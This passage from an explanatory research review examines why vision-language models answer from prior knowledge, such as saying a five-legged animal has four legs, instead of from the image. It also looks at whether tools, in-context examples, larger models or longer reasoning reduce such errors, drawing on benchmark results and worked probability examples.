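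| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.4 | +1.2 | +10.1 | −18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −2.2 | +2.9 | +9.5 | −14.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +0.5 | −5.8 | +4.4 | −3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −5.7 | −2.8 | +4.0 | −4.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −5.2 | +6.6 | −8.0 | +6.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.7 | +2.8 | +11.4 | −9.4 |

The close-ups helped both commercial models but hardly any of the open ones. Crops raised average accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points, but even the more useful close-up lowered accuracy on counting by 3.1 points. Sun and colleagues used the known location of the change to make the close-ups, so a system that had to find the right area itself would probably benefit less.

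Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini optional tools for cropping and enlarging images. Its accuracy on VLMBias was 25.08% with the tools available and 23.18% without them. It used them on only 29.66% of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 51.59%, but they may have been easier, since o4-mini selected them itself. On the animal questions where it used the tools, its accuracy was just 8.33%.

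Pointing, a different tool, worked far better on the animals. Moondream-2B, a small open model, can mark the position of each object it finds, and Vo and colleagues counted the marks. The count of legs was right for 74.36% of the altered animals, compared with 2.12% for the five leading models of early 2025. Two versions of Molmo, another open model that can point, got 83% and 90% right on the animals for which they pointed. Marking each leg separately makes it harder for a model to answer with the animal's usual number of legs. But every altered animal had one leg too many, so a model that tends to overcount would also do well here. Moondream got almost nothing right on the game boards and patterned grids, so pointing isn't a general remedy either.

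### Do examples in the prompt help?

Telling a model to trust the image helps only slightly. On VLMBias, telling models not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70. In CounterCount, warning models that some pictures were altered added 4.3 points.

Examples in the prompt may give a model more information than an instruction does. Adapting to these examples without any change to the model's parameters is called in-context learning. Vo and colleagues write that such examples do not help, while Wang and colleagues found in October 2026 that they can help a lot.

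Vo and colleagues' own numbers are more mixed than their summary. They showed two models one four-legged and one five-legged animal, with the correct numbers, before asking about another animal. In a further test, they added that the labels had been verified and that the new animal had an unusual number of legs:

| Prompt | o4-mini, accuracy (%) | o4-mini, bias rate (%) | GPT-4.1, accuracy (%) | GPT-4.1, bias rate (%) |
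|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.18 | 97.25 | 9.52 | 79.67 |
| Two examples | 1.84 | 80.51 | 25.27 | 70.70 |
| Two examples, verified labels and a hint | 8.30 | 13.04 | 60.81 | 30.40 |

The examples helped GPT-4.1 but barely helped o4-mini, whose reasoning sometimes included doubts about the labels. With the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number but gave some other wrong number 79% of the time, so removing the prior evidently wasn't enough for it to count correctly. GPT-4.1's score of 60.81% doesn't prove that it counted the legs either. Of the 91 animals, 68 had five legs, so copying "five" from the example every time would have scored 75%.

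Wang and colleagues used up to 32 examples. Each set contained the possible answers about equally often, so copying the most common one gained nothing, and mixed ordinary with altered pictures. Besides legs, their questions concerned colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. These are the changes in accuracy with 16 examples, in percentage points:

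| Model and task | Altered pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, all tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, all tasks | +27.2 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, counting legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |

If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, scores on ordinary pictures should have risen too. Other models with about 30 billion parameters also improved on ordinary and altered pictures combined, with gains ranging from 11.5 points for Gemma 4 31B to 30.3 points for Qwen3.5-27B. The Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and the larger of the two got worse at judging the direction of objects in altered pictures.

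Wang and colleagues attribute Vo and colleagues' result to too few examples with too little variety in the answers. This explanation is plausible and consistent with GPT-4.1's gain from just two examples. But the two studies also tested different models, and o4-mini might still treat the labels as unreliable when given more examples. Running o4-mini with 16 balanced examples would show whether it does.

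It is less clear why the examples work. Wang and colleagues found that they shift attention from tokens that identify the animal to tokens that show its legs, and conclude that the models could already count the legs but let the prior override them. The examples may also simply change the prior. In the earlier calculation, a model whose vision was right 95% of the time still had good reason to answer "four" because only one dog in 1,000 had five legs. If half of the examples are altered, the model may treat altered pictures as equally common. When its vision indicates five legs, the odds that there really are five are then

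0.95 / 0.05 = 19

so it should answer "five", although its vision is no better than before. It would also start to get about 5% of ordinary dogs wrong, much like the drop of 6–7 points that Wang and colleagues measured on ordinary animals. Their attention results fit this explanation too, since the legs matter more once unusual numbers are likely. Examples that show only ordinary animals could help separate the two explanations, because they demonstrate the task without suggesting that extra legs are common.

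Examples helped less when counting itself was hard. Among the altered animals, the gains were smaller for those with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Wang and colleagues also tested pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, for which there is no usual number. The examples didn't reliably improve accuracy on these pictures, and accuracy fell for some numbers, including 10 and 15.

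## Do larger models and longer reasoning reduce these failures?

Larger models and longer reasoning do not reliably reduce these failures. Larger versions follow the prior less in some model families and more in others. Longer reasoning is associated with fewer answers that match the prior, but the model often gives a different wrong answer instead.

### Why size could help or harm

A larger model may detect small details more reliably and weigh them more accurately against the prior. It also memorises more, so it may have a stronger prior that dogs have four legs. If both happen at once, a better model can do worse on a five-legged dog. Here is the earlier calculation with invented numbers for two models:

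| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| How often its vision is right | 95% | 99% |
| Share of dogs with five legs, according to its prior | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Odds of five legs when its vision indicates five | (1 × 0.95) / (9 × 0.05) ≈ 2.1 | (1 × 0.99) / (999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.1 |
| Answer | five | four |

The large model has better vision and a more realistic prior, but only the small model gets this picture right. On ordinary dogs, the small model is wrong 5% of the time and the large model is never wrong. A larger model's higher bias rate therefore doesn't mean its vision is worse.

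It also matters where the additional parameters are. If they are all in the language model, the encoder still misses the same details.

Comparing a small model from one company with a large one from another is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two also differ in training data, encoder and much else. Comparing successive versions has the same problem. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3 Pro depended less on the text than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a newer model isn't necessarily larger. Comparisons within one family are better, but *On the Limits of Scale* warns that models released under the same name can differ in their encoders and training data as well as their size.

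### Larger models on altered pictures

Vo and colleagues ran VLMBias on a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families, all from 2024 or early 2025. The numbers are percentages, and the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100:

| Model (billions of parameters) | Correct | Usual answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral (12) | 12.15 | 58.96 | 28.89 |
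| Pixtral Large (124) | 13.60 | 72.31 | 14.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7) | 16.62 | 52.56 | 30.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72) | 13.87 | 67.94 | 18.19 |
| Molmo (7) | 38.39 | 32.80 | 28.81 |
| Molmo (72) | 36.39 | 23.92 | 39.69 |

The larger Pixtral and Qwen models had bias rates about 1.26 times as high as the smaller ones. Vo and colleagues say this supports the idea that more knowledge leads to more bias. In the Molmo family, whose models can point at objects, larger models had lower bias rates. Within every family, accuracy differed by less than 3 points between sizes, so size mostly affected which wrong answers the models gave.

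A small model may also have a low bias rate just because it counts badly. If it often miscounts the legs of ordinary dogs, it will give the usual number less often for altered dogs too. Vo and colleagues checked the five commercial models on unaltered pictures, but they don't report such a check for Pixtral and Qwen.

Results for individual domains somewhat support the idea that larger models have both better vision and stronger priors. On the patterned grids, which involve no common knowledge, accuracy rose with model size, from 2.99% to 18.45% in Pixtral and from 13.43% to 20.24% in Qwen. On flags, it fell from 18.52% to 7.66% in Pixtral and from 23.75% to 11.25% in Qwen. The other domains showed no such clear pattern, and all four models got almost none of the animals right.

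Larger models in the newer Qwen3-VL family also had no clear advantage. When Lan and colleagues replaced objects in photographs, the larger models wrongly reported the original object slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter version.

### Reversed arrows

A fairer test of model size would also check whether each model can read the image when there is no misleading prior. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, July 2026) did this with UML class diagrams, which programmers use to plan software. Each box in these diagrams represents a kind of thing (a "class"), and the arrows show how the classes are related. For example, an inheritance arrow from "Elephant" to "Mammal" means that an elephant is a kind of mammal.

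Cheng and colleagues reversed such arrows and changed nothing else. If the arrow leads from "Mammal" to "Elephant", the correct answer to "Does Elephant inherit from Mammal?" is "false", even though elephants are mammals. The models could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and "unknown" counted as an error. In the prompts, the researchers explained the different arrows and instructed the models to ignore prior knowledge about the classes. A control version replaced the class names with initials, such as "D" for "Dog" and "A" for "Animal", so that only the arrow indicated the answer.

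These are the accuracies on reversed diagrams with two classes, in per cent:

| Billions of parameters | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.74 | 39.06 |
| 4 | 32.23 | 1.66 |
| 8 | 76.14 | 15.00 |
| 32 (Qwen) or 38 (InternVL) | 80.29 | 18.79 |

Qwen3-VL improved with size, while every larger InternVL3.5 model did worse than the smallest. Cheng and colleagues consider this decline largely an artifact, because most InternVL3.5 models failed the control. The 4-billion-parameter version got only 12.40% of the control questions right, although always answering "true" would have scored about 50%. It may have answered "unknown" very often or read the arrows backwards. Either way, its 1.66% on the reversed diagrams isn't good evidence that it followed a prior.

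The 38-billion-parameter version passed the control, so its low score looks more like bias. But a model could reach the 50% needed to pass the arrow-reading part without reading any arrows. Qwen3-VL's improvement is more convincing because a model that always gave the expected answer would fail on reversed diagrams.

The improvement didn't carry over to diagrams with three classes and all arrows reversed. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 32.24% on these, below both the 8-billion-parameter version (44.01%) and the smallest one (35.08%). Both kinds of diagram contradict the prior, so the prior alone can't explain the drop from 80%. The extra class may have made the diagram harder to read, or made it harder for the model to separate what the diagram shows from what the names suggest.

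Across the eight open models, accuracy was about 33 points lower on reversed diagrams than on ordinary ones, and quadrupling the image area did not change this gap.

With two classes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 90.73% on ordinary diagrams and 91.10% on reversed ones, so it had no measurable bias. GPT-5.4 Mini dropped from 97.95% to 87.95%. With three classes and reversed arrows, GPT-5.4 scored 86.05% and Mini scored 65.41%. Mini is presumably the smaller model, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of either. Both models now have successors.

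### Where smaller models win

Even on ordinary benchmarks, a smaller model sometimes beats a larger one. *On the Limits of Scale*, from October 2026, tested 19 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 families on 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks. It compared every pair of models within a family on each category of question, such as jigsaw puzzles or organic chemistry, and calculated

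net = (questions only the smaller model got right) − (questions only the larger model got right)

On 150 jigsaw questions, for example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was 24 percentage points more accurate than a 30-billion-parameter version. The smaller model was right on 45 questions that the larger one got wrong, and the reverse happened 9 times.

The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons. Of the 10,434 comparisons, 375 (3.6%) counted as "inverse scaling", which required a category with at least 20 questions and a net of at least 5.

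Many of the 375 cases could be due to chance. If two equally good models differ on 25 questions, the smaller one wins by at least 5 (15 to 10 or better) about 21% of the time. The same margin is stronger evidence if the models differ on only five questions, because the smaller one would win all five by chance only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

By this kind of test, 133 of the 375 cases were statistically significant. Correcting for the number of cases tested left 54 significant, and correcting for all 10,434 comparisons left only 16. With the second correction, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons.

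"Larger" is also ambiguous for some of these models. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The 4-billion-parameter model uses all of its parameters, so it uses more computation per token. When mixture-of-experts models were excluded, 193 cases remained.

Smaller models rarely beat much larger ones. In the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, the smallest model had a net lead of at least 5 over the largest in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Molmo 2 has just two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the smaller one had such a lead in 20 of 222 comparisons. The largest model in a family was also usually the best or nearly the best on a whole benchmark. The largest Qwen3-VL model had the highest accuracy in its family on all eight benchmarks. One exception was BLINK, where the smaller Molmo 2 model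 beat the larger one by 63.5% to 59.3%.

These results show the effect of model size in general, not its effect on language priors. A jigsaw puzzle has no usual answer, so a model that fails on one probably failed for another reason. Visual illusions are more relevant because a model may have memorised the textbook answers. The largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 7.6 points lower on them than the 2-billion-parameter version. But there were only 79 such questions, and the benchmark doesn't pair each illusion with an altered version, so memorisation is only one possible explanation.

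Counting doesn't always improve with size either. *On the Limits of Scale* cites the Qwen team's report, in which accuracy on CountBench, a counting benchmark, fell from 88.4% to 84.9% to 80.5% as Qwen3-VL grew from 2 to 4 to 8 billion parameters. This is a reason to doubt that stronger priors explain all the errors larger models make on altered pictures.

### Rewordings and rare things

In one example from VLMBias, the larger of two Molmo models was more sensitive to question wording, although a larger language model has more capacity to learn that two wordings mean the same thing. Averaged over all domains, changing the question from "How many …?" to "Count the …" raised the smaller model's accuracy from 32.16% to 44.61% and the larger model's from 26.82% to 45.97%. The five commercial models gained only 1.2 points on average.

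Both Molmo models pointed at objects far more often when the question told them to count. The wording therefore changed how they worked out the answer, which may not happen in models that can't point. The accuracies are also averages, so they don't show how many individual answers changed. The two Qwen2.5-VL models that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, cover too narrow a range to show much about the effect of size.

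For rare objects, the effect of model size has to be separated from the effect of the amount of training data. Parashar and colleagues found that a larger collection of captioned images helped rare concepts more than common ones, but a larger model trained on the same images might not improve in the same way. More parameters could help a model recognize objects that appear only a few times in its training data, but not objects that are missing from it.

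In *On the Limits of Scale*, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 beat the 14-billion-parameter version by 7.4 points on questions that involve recognising celebrities and by 5.0 points on those that involve recognising landmarks. However, celebrities and landmarks are often well represented in training data, and the scores aren't broken down by how famous each one is.

### When a model has seen the test

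Researchers developed VQA-CP, VQA-CE and VQA-VS to detect shortcuts, but at least the first two may be unreliable for measuring the effect of model size. VQA-CP only rearranges VQA v2, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) notes, so a VLM trained on VQA v2 may already have learned many of VQA-CP's test answers. VQA-CE is somewhat safer because all its questions come from VQA v2's validation set, but it has the same problem if a VLM's developers also trained on that set.

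Overlap can make size look like a remedy. Suppose that half of the test questions were in the training data of two models and that both models can answer 50% of all questions without having seen them. The small model also remembers the answers to 10% of the questions it has seen, and the large one remembers 40%. Their scores are then

small: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × (10% + 0.9 × 50%) = 52.5%

large: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × (40% + 0.6 × 50%) = 60%

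The large model leads by 7.5 points only because it has memorized more answers, not because its vision is better. *On the Limits of Scale* can't rule out a similar advantage, because its larger models may have seen more of the benchmark questions. If they had, the paper's results could understate how often smaller models are better.

Even without the overlap, VQA-CP wouldn't be a good test for VLMs. It reverses the answer frequencies between training and test, but a VLM trained on all of VQA v2, and on much else, has seen both parts, so a high score wouldn't show that it can cope with unexpected answers. To show that, the VLM would have to be trained on the VQA-CP training set alone, which would largely defeat the purpose of testing a VLM.

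### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This could in principle help with altered pictures, because a model that counts an animal's legs one by one is less likely to assume there are four. Vo and colleagues examined how the answers of three such models, o3, o4-mini and Grok 4, varied with the number of reasoning tokens. Accuracy rose with the number of tokens to a peak of about 40%, then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so after very long reasoning the models gave the usual answer less often but made more errors of other kinds. o3 used no reasoning tokens for 36.1% of the questions.

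When o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the picture, its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time. Vo and colleagues conclude that "overthinking" harms accuracy unless the model has tools.

However, the models chose how long to reason, and harder questions tend to draw longer reasoning. Suppose that longer reasoning raises accuracy by 10 points on every question, from 60% to 70% on easy ones and from 10% to 20% on hard ones. If the model reasons briefly about 80 easy and 20 hard questions, and at length about 20 easy and 80 hard ones, its accuracy is

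brief: (80 × 60% + 20 × 10%) / 100 = 50%

long: (20 × 70% + 80 × 20%) / 100 = 30%

Long reasoning looks harmful here although it helped with every question. The fall after the peak could have the same cause.

The rise in accuracy with time is also uncertain when o4-mini uses tools, because it spent different amounts of time on different domains. It averaged 5.5 seconds and 15.63% accuracy on logos, and 16.6 seconds and 51.04% accuracy on chess pieces. Pooling these two domains would make accuracy rise with time even if the extra time didn't improve accuracy in either one.

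To avoid this problem, researchers have to set the amount of reasoning themselves. Vo and colleagues did something similar with people, randomly assigning them to see each animal for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Accuracy on altered animals rose from 50% with the shortest time to 93.75% with the longest, and the share of usual answers fell from 34.44% to 5%. Because the assignment was random, harder questions can't explain the difference. But extra time to look differs from extra time to reason, and a model that reasons for longer may still be working with the same visual tokens.

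Vo and colleagues prompted models to locate each leg and then count the legs one by one, but this didn't improve accuracy significantly.

Of the five models in the main test, the three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) got 27–44% of the chess questions right, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got about 9%. A chessboard has a regular layout that a model can check square by square. Across all domains, however, the bias rates were nearly the same, at 74–77% for the reasoning models and 77% for the other two. The reasoning models also lost more accuracy when the subject's name appeared above the picture (4.0 to 6.6 points, against 2.7 to 2.8). They may have used the name as a starting point for their reasoning, which would strengthen the prior.

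*On the Limits of Scale* includes a more controlled test of reasoning. Its main results come from models with reasoning turned off. For the 375 cases in which the smaller model had won, both models answered the same questions again with an instruction to reason step by step. The smaller models' median net lead fell from 8 to 0, and the larger models correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that only the smaller models had got right before. In 96 cases, the smaller model still had a net lead of at least 5.

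Better reasoning by the larger model does not explain all of this change, because the smaller model became less accurate in 251 of the 375 cases. The cases were selected because the smaller model had done unusually well on them, and some of that was luck, so its lead would probably have shrunk with any new prompt. Repeating the test with a reworded prompt that still asked for a direct answer would show by how much.

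The smaller model kept its lead in 42.1% of the cases from BLINK, which tests visual perception, but in only 7.6% of those from the main test set of MMMU, which covers university subjects. Reasoning in words may help more with a chemistry problem than with seeing which piece fits a picture.
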